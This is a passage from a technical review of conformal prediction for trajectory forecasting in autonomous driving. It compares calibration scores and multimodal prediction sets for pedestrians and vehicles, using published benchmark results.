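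Alvarez, Sesia and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling*, use a limit on speed to fill the gaps between time steps. If the woman is inside her disc at one step, then a short time later she must be inside a larger disc with the same centre, whose radius has grown by the distance she could cover at top speed. The same reasoning applies backwards from the next step, so at any time in between she must be in the overlap of the two enlarged discs. If the speed limit always holds, the continuous region keeps the full coverage of the original discs.

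Suppose the discs have a radius of 0.5 metres, their centres are 0.5 metres apart, and nobody moves faster than 3 metres a second. Halfway between the steps, each disc has grown to a radius of 1.1 metres. Their overlap covers 2.7 square metres, compared with 0.8 for the disc at either end. More frequent forecasts would reduce this growth. The speed limit can also shrink a disc, because a person can move at most 1.2 metres from her current position in 0.4 seconds.

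An engineer who doesn't know the top speed can estimate it from recordings with a high frame rate. Even these recordings miss some peaks in speed, so Alvarez and colleagues add an allowance. They remove frames from the recordings, measure how much the top speed appears to drop, and assume that the original recordings tend to miss no more than that drop. The estimated limit has its own failure probability, which the engineer must add to that of the discs.

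In the main test, an object moved along a line with a known top speed. The target was 90 per cent coverage, with the 10 per cent failure probability split equally between discs and speed. Average coverage over the whole continuous path was 95 per cent. The estimated top speed was always above the true one, so the 5 per cent reserved for speed went unused. Top speed will be harder to estimate from pedestrian recordings, because tracking errors look like movement. An error of 5 centimetres between two video frames 0.04 seconds apart changes the measured speed by as much as 1.25 metres a second, a normal walking pace.

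### People who turn

Suppose 90 per cent of people on a pavement walk straight on and 10 per cent turn into the road. If the discs always contain the people who walk on and never contain those who turn, coverage is 90 per cent. This average over everyone is called marginal coverage. Coverage within a particular type of person or situation is called conditional coverage, and it is zero for the people who turn.

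Conformal prediction can easily produce this result. Suppose the forecaster always predicts that people will walk straight, and its error is at most 0.5 metres for those who do and between 4.5 and 5.5 metres for those who turn. Nine of the 99 pedestrians in the calibration set turned. The 90th smallest error then comes from someone who walked straight, so the radius is at most 0.5 metres and the disc misses everyone who turns.

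If ten of the 99 had turned, the 90th smallest error would be the smallest error among those ten, probably about 4.6 metres. One more person turning would have enlarged the disc from less than 1 square metre to about 66, and it would still miss ten out of eleven people who turn. Sets made of several pieces suit this problem better than a single disc, but whatever the set's shape, we cannot tell from marginal coverage which people fall outside it.

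Ideally, coverage would be 90 per cent in every situation, down to the person's exact position, speed and surroundings. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee this from a finite sample unless its sets are uselessly large. Suppose the calibration data contain 10,000 people, but none who approached a particular kerb at a particular speed and angle. If nothing is known about how behaviour varies between similar situations, the data cannot rule out any behaviour in this one, so only a practically unlimited set could guarantee 90 per cent coverage.

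Calibrating by group is a partial remedy. The engineer sorts the recordings by something the car can observe when it makes the forecast, then computes a separate radius for each group. If the cases within a group are exchangeable, that group gets its own 90 per cent guarantee.

"People who turn" cannot be such a group, because the car cannot yet identify them, but grouping pedestrians by a sign that often precedes a turn can still help those who turn. Suppose a fifth of pedestrians look over their shoulder, half of those then turn, and nobody turns without looking first. A 90 per cent set for those who look misses at most a tenth of them. Even if everyone it misses turns, it contains at least 80 per cent of the people who turn. The other four-fifths of pedestrians can keep their small discs.

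Every group needs its own calibration data. If a group makes up 5 per cent of pedestrians, an engineer needs about 2,000 independent cases to get 100 from that group, and even then the group's deployed coverage will vary by about 3 percentage points. Narrower groups describe people better but leave fewer calibration cases in each group.

Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, calibrated separately for each of four driving scenarios by running CopulaCPTS on errors along and across the route. They used nuPlan, which has more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and a network that predicts several possible paths per vehicle over 8 seconds. The table gives the measured whole-path coverage and the average area in square metres.

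| Scenario | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1%, 29 m² | 96.9%, 96 m² | 99.0%, 529 m² |
| Roundabout | 84.8%, 41 m² | 92.8%, 118 m² | 96.5%, 390 m² |
| Lane change | 82.7%, 69 m² | 88.3%, 233 m² | 93.7%, 657 m² |
| Intersection | 83.0%, 303 m² | 91.6%, 691 m² | 95.8%, 1,313 m² |

At the 90 per cent target, the regions at intersections were seven times as large as those in normal driving. A single calibration for all four scenarios would therefore probably give regions that are too large in normal driving and too small at intersections. Shu and colleagues compared the scenarios only with each other, not with a shared calibration, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

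Coverage for lane changes fell below the target at both 90 and 95 per cent. A shortfall of 1.7 points could be chance if there were only a few hundred test cases, but the scoring may also have contributed. During calibration, Shu and colleagues took the error of whichever predicted path was closest at each step, separately for each direction. The coverage in the table comes from a stricter test, in which a single predicted path had to stay close enough at every step. The test is lenient in another way, because any one of the predicted paths could meet this requirement, while the area is an average per path. A planner that had to avoid the regions around all of them would lose more space than the table suggests.

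### Bands that adapt to the person

Grouping fails when the car can't observe what makes someone unpredictable. Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia (2024), in *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories*, give the example of a street at night where 90 per cent of the people crossing are sober and 10 per cent are drunk. The car can observe only how they move. Their method, CAFHT, therefore sets the width of each person's band (the sequence of regions along the path) using recent errors in forecasting that person's movement.

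CAFHT starts with adaptive conformal inference, which widens the next region after a miss and narrows it after a hit. On its own, this procedure controls only the long-run share of misses along one path. Zhou and colleagues run it on every calibration path and record the largest amount by which the path left its band, relative to the band's width at that moment. They rank these amounts, select one in the usual way, and widen every new band by that proportion. The resulting bands have the same whole-path guarantee as those of Cleaveland and colleagues, but they are wider for an erratic walker than for a steady one. A separate part of the calibration data is used to set how much the band changes after each hit or miss.

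The test of CAFHT used 1,291 simulated ORCA pedestrians, a random 10 per cent of whom had extra noise added to their paths to make them more erratic. Each of 100 repetitions used 1,000 paths for training and calibration and the other 291 for testing. The rival method, NCTP, used the largest scaled error along each path and did not adapt to the person. At a medium noise level, both methods covered 90 per cent of all paths. NCTP covered 98.9 per cent of the steady walkers but only 12.5 per cent of the erratic ones, while CAFHT covered 94.9 and 49.2 per cent, with slightly narrower bands on average. A union-bound method covered everyone, but only because its bands filled the whole range of positions.

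The improvement is large, but CAFHT still missed half of the erratic walkers, and at the highest noise level it missed 64 per cent of them. Adapting is also a disadvantage when the noise is the same for every pedestrian. In that case, CAFHT's bands were 17 per cent wider than NCTP's, at nearly the same coverage.

These bands cover only one step ahead, because each region depends on the position just before it. Zhou and colleagues describe an extension to longer forecasts, but a planner that needs all 4.8 seconds at once has fewer recent errors to learn from. The woman at the kerb may walk steadily until she turns, so her band would be narrow when she reaches the kerb and would widen only after she had left it.

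## Building sets when several paths are possible

Suppose that in 4.8 seconds a pedestrian is equally likely to be near either of two spots, one in the road and the other 4 metres away on the pavement. Her exact position follows a circular Gaussian centred on the spot she chooses, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A forecaster limited to one path predicts the midpoint. The pedestrian ends up about 2 metres from it either way, so a disc centred there needs a radius of about 2.4 metres for 90 per cent coverage. The disc covers about 18 square metres, most of which she will almost never occupy.

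Two discs with a radius of 0.64 metres, one around each spot, also contain the pedestrian in 90 per cent of cases. Together they cover 2.6 square metres, a seventh of the single disc's area, and leave a gap of 2.7 metres that a small robot could drive through. More calibration data cannot split the single disc in two, because the rank formula determines only the set's size, while its shape depends on the nonconformity score. Every score gives valid coverage, so the engineer can choose one whose sets come in several pieces.

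### Distance to the nearest predicted path

For forecasters that draw random samples, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples*, measure the error from the nearest sample. Their method, PCP, has four steps:

1. For each calibration case, draw K samples of the future position, ŷ₁ to ŷ_K.
2. Take the distance from the true position y to the nearest sample as the score: s = min over k of |y − ŷ_k|.
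3. Select one score by the usual rank formula and call it r.
4. For a new pedestrian, draw K fresh samples and put a disc of radius r around each. The prediction set is the union of the discs.

The pedestrian is inside at least one disc exactly when her distance to the nearest sample is at most r, so the rank argument applies to the union of the discs as a whole. Overlapping discs form a single region, while discs in the road stay separate from those on the pavement.

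Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds even though the forecaster's samples are random and would differ if it ran again. They treat the samples as part of the case, so each case consists of the observed past, the true future and K samples drawn for that case alone. If the original cases are exchangeable and the same procedure draws every batch of samples, the enlarged cases are exchangeable too, and so are their scores.

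The proof no longer applies if the procedure changes between calibration and use. An engineer who calibrates with 20 samples and then switches to 10 to save time will get larger scores on the road than in the calibration data. Redrawing the samples until they look plausible has a similar effect, unless the engineer also did this during calibration.

The 90 per cent is an average over the random draws as well as over people. Two runs on the same input give different sets, and one may contain the pedestrian's true position while the other misses it. If a planner draws new samples ten times a second, the discs will also jump about when nothing in the street has changed. Reusing the same random numbers for every case would reduce the jumping and keep the average guarantee, because it makes the forecaster deterministic.

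The method works unchanged with a deterministic forecaster that lists K paths. The listed positions replace the samples in all four steps, and the set has one disc per path. A list can cover the alternatives with fewer paths than sampling needs. If training corrected only the listed path closest to the one the pedestrian took, as in the work of Cui and colleagues, six listed paths may cover six alternatives, whereas twenty samples may mostly repeat the most likely one.

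Wang and colleagues tested PCP on New York taxi trips, predicting where a passenger would get out from the time and place of pick-up. With 1,000 samples per trip, 2,000 calibration trips and a 90 per cent target, PCP covered 90 per cent of drop-offs. Its sets had less than half the area of the smallest sets from methods that return a single connected region. The PCP sets were concentrated on downtown Manhattan and the two airports and left out much of the area between them.

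### How many samples, and what happens when all of them miss

In the earlier example of a pedestrian with two equally likely spots, suppose the forecaster's samples follow the true distribution exactly. All K samples then land at the wrong spot with probability 1/2^K. For one, two and three samples, this is 50, 25 and 12.5 per cent, which is above the 10 per cent miss rate allowed for the set, so the discs have to reach across the 4-metre gap. The radius is about 4.4 metres with one sample. With 20 samples, it falls to about 0.38 metres, and the union of the discs covers about 3.7 square metres on average.

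More samples shrink the set further, but only to about 3.3 square metres, a quarter more than the two ideal discs. When K is large, the number of samples within r of a position y is roughly a Poisson variable with mean Kπr²f(y), where f is the forecast density. The union therefore misses y with probability exp(−Kπr²f(y)). Choosing r so that this probability averages 10 per cent over the positions the pedestrian may take gives the 3.3 square metres. The set stays larger than the ideal discs because stray samples at the edge get discs as large as those in the middle.

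In Wang and colleagues' tests, the sets also shrank quickly at first and then slowly. To remove stray samples, they propose a variant that discards the samples with the lowest predicted density, both in calibration and in use. In the taxi test, this cut the area of the sets by another 28 per cent, with a measured coverage of 89 per cent. This variant works only if the forecaster can compute a density for its samples.

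Rare modes need many samples, because a mode with probability p is absent from all K samples with probability (1 − p)^K. With 20 samples, that is 0.1 per cent for a mode with a probability of 30 per cent, 12 per cent for one of 10 per cent, and 36 per cent for one of 5 per cent. If 5 per cent of people step into the road, the set misses them for this reason in only 1.8 per cent of all cases. Calibration that allows a failure probability of 10 per cent can tolerate these misses without enlarging any disc, even though the set leaves out more than a third of the people who step into the road. With 100 samples, the share of these people left out falls to 0.6 per cent.

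Drawing more samples does not help if the forecaster never predicts the mode. If every sample follows the pavement, the union, like the single disc around a straight-ahead forecast, stays small and misses everyone who crosses, unless crossing is common enough to force a much larger radius around every sample.

### Staying with one path or switching between them

To cover a whole path, the engineer puts a disc around every predicted position at every step, which turns each predicted path into a tube. The weights of Cleaveland and colleagues, here w_t for step t, can again combine the steps into one score. With several predicted paths, there are two ways to do so:

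- one path throughout: min over k of (max over t of w_t|y_t − ŷ_k,t|)
- switching allowed: max over t of (min over k of w_t|y_t − ŷ_k,t|)

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb and then returns to the pavement, and the predictions are scored by their largest error over two equally weighted time steps. The predicted crossing path is off by 0.3 metres at the first step and 1.5 metres at the second, and the predicted pavement path is off by 2.0 metres and then 0.4 metres. If the closest path can be chosen separately at each step, the errors are 0.3 and 0.4 metres, so the score is 0.4 metres. If the same path must be used at both steps, the crossing path has the smaller maximum error, so the score is 1.5 metres.

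The switching score is never larger than the stricter score, so its calibrated discs are never larger. The set it defines includes paths that nobody could walk, such as a jump from the road to the pavement within 0.4 seconds. This doesn't matter to a planner that stays out of every disc at every step, because it only needs the woman to be in one of the discs at each step. A planner that prepares one manoeuvre in case she crosses and another in case she follows the pavement needs the stricter score, because each manoeuvre relies on her staying in one tube.

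Published coverage figures use two different definitions of coverage. *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates* (Tumu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) counts a path as covered even if different predicted paths fit it at different steps. *Conformal Trajectory Prediction with Multi-View Data Integration in Cooperative Driving* (Chen, Bhadani and Head, 2024) requires one predicted path to fit at every step.

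### Regions from a predicted density

Some forecasters, such as mixture density networks, output a density f(y) for the future position. The engineer can then score each calibration case by −f(y) at the position the person reached, so the score is high when the forecaster assigned that position a low density. The rank formula selects one score, −t, and the set for a new pedestrian is every position with a predicted density of at least t. The engineer doesn't have to choose the number of pieces, because each separate peak above t produces its own piece and a peak that falls below t adds none.

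The same method also works for a ranked list of paths. The engineer places a Gaussian of the same width σ on each path and weights it by the path's probability p_k. The score at each position y uses only the highest weighted Gaussian there, so it becomes the minimum over k of |y − ŷ_k|²/(2σ²) − ln p_k. More likely paths then get larger discs, and very unlikely ones get none.

With a perfect forecaster and plenty of calibration data, no rule gives a smaller average area than the density set at the same coverage. The density set saves area by covering a smaller share of the people who take rarer paths. Suppose the pedestrian stays on the pavement with a probability of 80 per cent and crosses with a probability of 20 per cent, with the same spread as before. The density set is then a disc of radius 0.71 metres on the pavement and one of radius 0.50 metres in the road, with a total area of 2.35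 square metres instead of 2.6. It contains 94 per cent of the people who stay but only 75 per cent of those who cross. If the probability of crossing is 5 per cent or less, the set has no disc in the road.

The fixed threshold t can also produce an empty set for a pedestrian whose movement is hard to predict. A forecast with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres has a peak density of 1.8 per square metre, while one with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres has a peak of 0.07. If t is 0.1, the second forecast never reaches the threshold, so its set is empty. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (Dheur, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) shows such empty sets in a simulated example, at target coverages of 20 and 40 per cent. A planner that treated an empty set as free space could choose a path that hits the pedestrian.

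HPD-split avoids this by using as its score the total probability that the forecast gives to positions with a higher density than the true one. The score is 0 if the person went to the most likely position and close to 1 if she went somewhere very unlikely. Dheur and colleagues estimate it by drawing samples from the forecast and calculating the fraction that have a higher density than the true position. If the rank formula gives a score of 0.97, each new set is the smallest region that holds 97 per cent of the forecast's probability. When the forecast is uncertain, that region is large instead of empty.

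Dheur and colleagues prove that PCP, a sample-based method, is equivalent to a density-based method that places an identical round bump on every sample and uses the highest bump at each position as the density. PCP therefore shares the weakness of a fixed threshold, since K discs of radius r never cover more than Kπr², however uncertain the forecast is. To fix this, they propose C-PCP, which draws a second batch of samples for each case and measures how far each one lies from the first batch. The score is the share of the second batch that lies no further from the first batch than the true position does. The discs grow when the samples are widely scattered. C-PCP also works for diffusion models, which produce samples but no readily available density.

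Dheur and colleagues compared nine methods on 13 datasets, none of them about trajectories. All nine reached their target coverage on average. HPD-split and C-PCP were among the three that kept coverage most even across inputs, while PCP and the plain density score were among the least even. The methods that drew samples for every case typically took 100 to 200 times as long as the others. That would be a serious problem for a car with 20 pedestrians in view, although graphics cards can draw many samples at once.

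### Simple shapes fitted to past errors

Density regions can have any outline, including holes and ragged edges, and Tumu and colleagues argue that this makes them unsuitable for planning in real time. They restrict each piece to an ellipse, a box or a convex polygon (one without dents). Their forecaster predicts only one path, and the pieces come from patterns in its past errors:

1. Split the calibration data into two parts. On the first part, record the direction and length of every error.
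2. Estimate the density of these errors, keep the densest region that holds 90 per cent of it, and sort this region into clusters.
3. Fit the smallest ellipse, box or polygon that contains each cluster.
4. On the second part, score each error by how far it lies outside the nearest shape, or how deep inside, after putting the shapes on a common scale.
5. Select one score by the rank formula and enlarge or shrink all the shapes accordingly.

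The second part is necessary because the shapes fit the first part too well. A polygon drawn around a cluster contains every point in it, but a new error may fall just outside. Scores computed on the first part would therefore be too small, as they would be on training data.

Tumu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that goes straight, turns left or turns right at an intersection with equal probability. The forecaster assumed that the car would keep its current speed and rate of turn. With 3,333 cases in each part of the calibration data and a 90 per cent coverage target, three polygons for the car's position after 5 seconds had 69 per cent less area than a circle. The reduction was 67 per cent for ellipses and 59 per cent for boxes. Checking whether the positions in all 3,334 test cases lay inside the shapes took 3 milliseconds. On the same benchmark, Lützow and colleagues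 later found that unions of three ellipses were substantially smaller than single ellipses over 500 calibration runs.

These results come from one intersection where every car has the same three options. The pieces have the same shape and position relative to every forecast, so the set for a pedestrian beside a long wall would still include a piece for turning into the wall. The engineer also has to measure errors relative to the walking direction. Otherwise, left turns by people walking north and south would produce errors in opposite directions, and more clusters would be needed. A forecaster that predicts several paths from the scene avoids both problems, if its paths are good.

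### Which forecaster suits which score

The table pairs each kind of forecast with a score that suits it, but other pairings are possible. For example, an engineer can draw samples from a mixture and use PCP.

| Forecast | Type of forecaster | Score | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | Stochastic | Distance to the nearest sample | Many equal discs, different on each run |
| List of paths without probabilities | Deterministic | Distance to the nearest path | One equal disc per path |
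| List of paths with probabilities | Deterministic | Distance adjusted for probability | Larger discs around likelier paths |
| Gaussian mixture | Deterministic | Predicted density or HPD-split | Regions around the peaks |
| One path | Deterministic | Distance outside the nearest fitted shape | The same pieces around every forecast |

### What to do with the probabilities of the modes

Many forecasting models assign a probability to each path, but according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), researchers rarely check these probabilities against what happened. Chen and colleagues show cases where the top-ranked path was not the closest to the one actually taken. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) proposes training a network to output a distribution over the path probabilities, which also indicates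 how uncertain they are.

Wrong probabilities inside a score don't harm average coverage, and neither do wrong spreads or rules that delete modes. For example, the DD-MDN forecaster of Hetzel and colleagues prunes mixture components that are unnecessary for a given input. Average coverage holds if the calibration uses the pruned forecasts, but not if the planner starts pruning after calibration.

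A planner that avoids only the likeliest piece of a prediction set loses some of the set's coverage. Consider a set of two equal discs, one around each place the pedestrian might go, that together contain her in 90 per cent of cases. If the two places are equally likely, either disc alone contains her in only 45 per cent of cases. If she stays on the pavement with a probability of 80 per cent, the pavement disc alone contains her in 72 per cent of cases, and the other 28 per cent include every case in which she crosses.

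The engineer could calibrate only the most likely piece, using the distance to the top-ranked path as the score. To reach 90 per cent, the disc around the pavement spot would have to include half of the people who cross, who are 4 metres away. Its radius would be about 4 metres and its area about 50 square metres, nearly 20 times that of the two small discs that result from keeping the unlikely piece too. Some planners keep several modes. The planner in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) takes a mixture forecast with a probability for each mode and prepares for the different futures.

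Even a planner that avoids every piece of the prediction set may be poorly protected against a rare mode, because the set can reach its target coverage on average while often missing pedestrians who follow that mode. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) therefore calibrates each mode separately. Its method predicts how well a vehicle's future path will satisfy a safety rule, but the same idea applies to predicting positions.

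For pedestrians, the engineer would sort the calibration cases by what people did. Errors for those who crossed set the radius of a disc around the predicted crossing path, and errors for those who stayed set the radius of a disc around the pavement path. Every new pedestrian gets both discs. Someone who crosses is then inside the crossing disc, and therefore inside the union, with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This doesn't require knowing in advance who will cross, because the car always allows for a crossing.

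This is stronger than the average guarantee and, for a car, probably worth the drawbacks. The forecaster has to predict a crossing path for every pedestrian, and the calibration data have to contain enough people who crossed, preferably hundreds. The disc in the road also remains when crossing is very unlikely, so the car loses some usable space beside every pedestrian on the pavement.

### Tests on recorded traffic and pedestrians

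Chen and colleagues compared several calibration methods on one forecaster, using vehicle data from V2X-Seq, which contains 51,146 scenes recorded by both a vehicle and roadside sensors. The forecaster predicted six paths per road user for the next 5 seconds, in 50 steps, with a spread for each position. For calibration, they used the errors of whichever path had the smallest average distance to the true path. The table shows their results at a 90 per cent target.

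| Method | Score | Whole-path coverage | Average area around one path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own regions | None | 31% | 215 m² |
| Union bound | Distance | 99% | 3,672 m² |
| Union bound | Error along each axis | 99% | 1,139 m² |
| Union bound | Error divided by predicted spread | 99% | 25,098 m² |
| CopulaCPTS | Distance | 93% | 65 m² |
| CopulaCPTS | Error along each axis | 88% | 43 m² |
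| CopulaCPTS | Error divided by predicted spread | 86% | 7,635 m² |

The network's own regions contained the vehicle at 78 per cent of individual steps, but they contained only 31 per cent of whole paths. The union bound produced very large regions because it requires 99.8 per cent coverage at each of the 50 steps. CopulaCPTS with plain distance did best among the methods that reached the target coverage. It covered three times as many whole paths as the network's own regions, with less than a third of their area.

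Dividing by the predicted spread made the regions far too large here. Chen and colleagues suggest that the spread was not directly related to the percentiles of the real errors. A few vehicles with very large predicted spreads may also have dominated the averages. Because a predicted spread may be a poor scale for the score, an engineer should compare the scaled score with plain distance on separate data.

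The areas in this study understate what a planner would have to avoid. A path counted as covered if any of the six tubes contained it, but the reported area is only that of the tube that contained the vehicle at the most steps. That tube can be identified only afterwards, so a planner has to avoid all six, and 65 square metres could become as much as 390 if the tubes do not overlap. The study is good evidence about ways of calibrating across time steps, but it does not show that six tubes take up less space than one large region.

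A later comparison, in Zhang and Alanwar's *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), includes pedestrians and counts all the pieces of each prediction set. Their forecaster describes each future as a central path plus three kinds of deviation: on-off switches that select a mode, a bounded term that adds steady drift, and Gaussian noise that covers the rest. Three switches give eight modes. For the mode that best fits the whole path, the score is the largest error in any of the 24 predicted coordinates, after subtracting the possible drift and dividing by the noise. The resulting set is a union of up to eight boxes, and the same mode has to fit at all 12 steps.

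On the five ETH-UCY scenes, Zhang and Alanwar compared this union with a single box and with a union built from the components of an ordinary Gaussian mixture. Average coverage was between 88 and 90 per cent for all three, and the new union had the smallest volume in every scene except HOTEL, where the mixture's union was smaller. In the ETH scene, the mixture's union was larger than the single box, so splitting a set into pieces does not always make it smaller. The mixture also came from a separately trained network, so its results depend on the quality of the forecasts as well as the shape of the sets. The comparison did not include PCP or density regions.

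## The trade-off between tight sets and valid sets

An engineer can shrink a prediction set without losing coverage by improving the forecaster or the nonconformity score. Accepting a higher failure probability δ also shrinks the set, but it lowers coverage.

How much a prediction set must grow to reach higher coverage depends on how large the rare errors are. If errors follow a circular Gaussian, the area of the disc for coverage 1 − δ is proportional to ln(1/δ). Compared with 90 per cent coverage, 95 per cent then requires 30 per cent more area, 99 per cent requires twice the area and 99.9 per cent requires three times the area. Real errors can require much larger increases. If most cases are easy to forecast but a few have very large errors, a higher target can force every region to be large enough to cover some of those few.

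Reducing every forecast error by 20 per cent reduces the area of the prediction discs by 36 per cent. But a lower average error does not guarantee smaller discs. Suppose one forecaster is always off by 1 metre, and another is off by 0.3 metres in 85 per cent of cases and by 3 metres in the rest. The second has a lower average error, about 0.7 metres, but its 90 per cent disc needs a radius of 3 metres, which gives it nine times the area of the first forecaster's disc.

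*Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* improves on the score used by Cleaveland and colleagues, who multiplied the error at each step by a weight. The newer method subtracts an allowance r_t from the error at step t and uses the largest remainder along the path as the score. If calibration selects the value C, the disc at step t has radius r_t + C. The method uses half of the calibration paths to choose the allowances, by finding the discs with the smallest total radius that still contain enough whole paths. It uses the other half to determine C.

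At the same target coverage, the new method reduced the total size of the regions by 14 to 17 per cent compared with the weights, in tests on two particle simulations, a simulated drone and Covid-19 case numbers. The comparison slightly favours the new method on the particle data, because the weights took so long to compute that they had to be chosen on a tenth of the calibration paths instead of half.

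### A valid set is easy to build

If no pedestrian moves faster than 3 metres a second, a disc with a radius of 14.4 metres around a pedestrian's current position will contain her 4.8 seconds later. This set has 100 per cent coverage and needs no forecaster or calibration data, but its area is 650 square metres, so a car that had to stay outside it could not drive past her.

Conformal prediction around a poor forecast has much the same result. Long and colleagues took 49,787 recorded paths from the nuScenes driving dataset and forecast each one by assuming that the road user would keep its speed and heading. After six seconds, half of these forecasts were off by more than 9.4 metres and a tenth by more than 23.8 metres. For one turning vehicle, the radius of the calibrated discs grew from about 1 metre at half a second to about 27 metres at six seconds. The forecast went straight and missed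 the turn, but the discs still contained the true path.

The last of these discs covers about 2,300 square metres, roughly a third of a football pitch. Its 90 per cent coverage is valid, but the disc is so large that it is almost useless to a planner. Long and colleagues calibrated each step separately, so the coverage guarantee does not extend to the whole path. A pedestrian's discs would be smaller, because people on foot cover less ground in six seconds.

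In the nuScenes test, greater confidence in a single deployed system also required larger discs. With 1,000 calibration cases, the disc for six seconds ahead had an average radius of 24.0 metres under the average guarantee. To be 90 per cent confident that the deployed system reaches 90 per cent coverage, Long and colleagues needed 24.8 metres, which adds 7 per cent to the area. Two other formulas for the same guarantee gave 26.2 and 26.8 metres, adding 19 and 25 per cent, mostly because the formulas are simpler.

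A claim that one method gives tighter sets than another needs both the size of the sets and their measured coverage, because small sets can have poor coverage. *ELLIPSE* (2026), which predicts a robot's waypoints on staircases, compared several kinds of 90 per cent set. The smallest came from a model calibrated only on clean demonstrations, and they had the worst coverage on new staircases.

### Three 90 per cent sets on the same pedestrian scenes

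Zhang and Alanwar report both figures for the five ETH-UCY scenes. For each scene, they trained on the other four, then calibrated on half of the held-out scene and tested on the other half. Their union of boxes and the single box both use the new forecaster, while the third set is the union from a separately trained eight-component Gaussian mixture.

Each path has 12 positions with two coordinates each, so each set is a region in 24 dimensions. Each table cell lists the measured coverage as a percentage, followed by the base-10 logarithm of the volume. The length in brackets is the side of a 24-dimensional cube with the same volume, which is easier to picture.

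| Scene | Union from the new forecaster | Single box | Union from the Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 89.0%, 20.0 (6.8 m) | 87.4%, 22.0 (8.3 m) | 86.8%, 23.7 (9.7 m) |
| HOTEL | 93.0%, 15.1 (4.3 m) | 85.8%, 15.5 (4.4 m) | 84.6%, 11.6 (3.0 m) |
| UNIV | 89.6%, 7.1 (2.0 m) | 89.9%, 13.6 (3.7 m) | 90.7%, 11.3 (3.0 m) |
| ZARA1 | 89.2%, 3.9 (1.5 m) | 91.0%, 13.1 (3.5 m) | 90.2%, 10.1 (2.6 m) |
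| ZARA2 | 90.4%, 3.7 (1.4 m) | 91.1%, 13.2 (3.5 m) | 89.6%, 12.8 (3.4 m) |
| Average | 90.3%, 10.0 (2.6 m) | 89.0%, 15.5 (4.4 m) | 88.4%, 13.9 (3.8 m) |

On average, the new union is 5.5 orders of magnitude smaller in volume than the single box. Spread over 24 dimensions, this difference makes the single box about 10^(5.5/24) ≈ 1.7 times as wide in each dimension, or 2.9 times as large in area at each step. By the same calculation, the mixture's union is 1.5 times as wide as the new one. The new union's advantage over the single box ranges from almost nothing in HOTEL to a factor of 2.5 per dimension in ZARA2.

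Some of the advantage over the single box probably comes from that box's fixed width rather than from having several pieces. The single box is equally wide at every step from 0.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead. If errors grow in proportion to time, a box that grows with them has a typical width 2.3 times smaller at the same coverage, which alone could account for the whole average difference. The mixture is the fairer comparison because its boxes scale with the predicted spread.

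The ranking reverses on HOTEL, where the mixture's union is 3.5 orders of magnitude smaller, or 1.4 times narrower per dimension. Zhang and Alanwar attribute this to pedestrians following a few tightly bunched routes around an entrance, which the mixture's components fit closely.

In HOTEL, however, the mixture's union contained 84.6 per cent of paths and the new union 93.0 per cent. If the errors were Gaussian, raising the mixture's coverage to 93 per cent would enlarge its union by between 1 and 2.5 orders of magnitude, depending on how strongly errors in different coordinates are correlated. This would reduce the reversal but not eliminate it. In the ZARA scenes, the new union had slightly lower coverage than the single box, but correcting for this would change the volumes by at most about half an order of magnitude, and they differ by more than nine orders of magnitude.

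The coverage figures are uncertain by several points. In another test with the same kind of split, Zhang and Alanwar measured 94.5 per cent for the new union in ETH and 90.3 per cent in HOTEL, instead of 89.0 and 93.0 per cent. If the random halves contained overlapping windows from the same people, the results are weaker evidence of coverage for pedestrians the system has never seen.

A 24-dimensional volume is also an odd measure of the space a planner loses. Narrowing the box from 20 to 10 centimetres at the first step reduces the volume by the same factor as narrowing it from 4 to 2 metres at the last step, but only the second change frees useful room. The area of the union at each step would be more informative.

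### How tightening can void the guarantee

The rank argument holds only if the engineer fixes the score before looking at the calibration data. If the engineer uses those data to choose the score, the score will tend to fit the calibration cases better than new ones, and the sets will be too small.

Suppose an engineer has 99 calibration cases and tries ten equally good scores. Each score's disc covers 90 per cent of new pedestrians on average across calibration samples, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The engineer keeps the score with the smallest disc, which is usually the one whose calibration errors happened to be unusually small. If errors under the ten scores are unrelated, the chosen disc covers only about 85 per cent of new pedestrians on average. With 999 cases, it covers about 88.5 per cent. Scores computed on the same people are usually correlated, which reduces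 the loss of coverage, but the engineer doesn't know by how much.

The same thing happens when an engineer tries 5, 10 and 20 sampled paths per pedestrian and keeps the number that gives the smallest union on the calibration data. It also happens when someone deletes a recording because its score looks implausibly large, unless the same rule would reject such a case on the road before anyone knows the outcome. Adjusting the method until coverage on the test data is 90 per cent has the same effect, because the test data then no longer measure coverage on new cases.

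The problem gets worse as the shape becomes freer to adapt. In the earlier example of CopulaCPTS, with a separate threshold for each of 12 independent steps and only nine paths, coverage could fall to 28 per cent. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* proves that its allowances give the smallest possible average radius on the paths used to choose them, but states that discs calibrated on those same paths are not valid.

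The simplest remedy is to make every other choice, including the shape of the sets, on separate recordings and use the calibration data only once, to set the final radius. The separate recordings can even be the training data. Prediction errors are smaller there than on new data, but the final calibration corrects the overall size of the sets, so a badly chosen shape makes them larger without reducing coverage.

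If the engineer has to take the other recordings from the calibration data, fewer cases remain to set the radius. Lützow and colleagues measured the effect on the intersection benchmark of Tumu and colleagues, using 2,000 simulated vehicle paths and a 95 per cent coverage target. For positions three seconds ahead, the coverage of a deployed system had a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points when all 2,000 cases were used to set the size of a plain circle. The standard deviation rose to between 0.7 and 1.0 points when some of the cases were used to fit ellipses instead.

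### Fitting the shape and the size together

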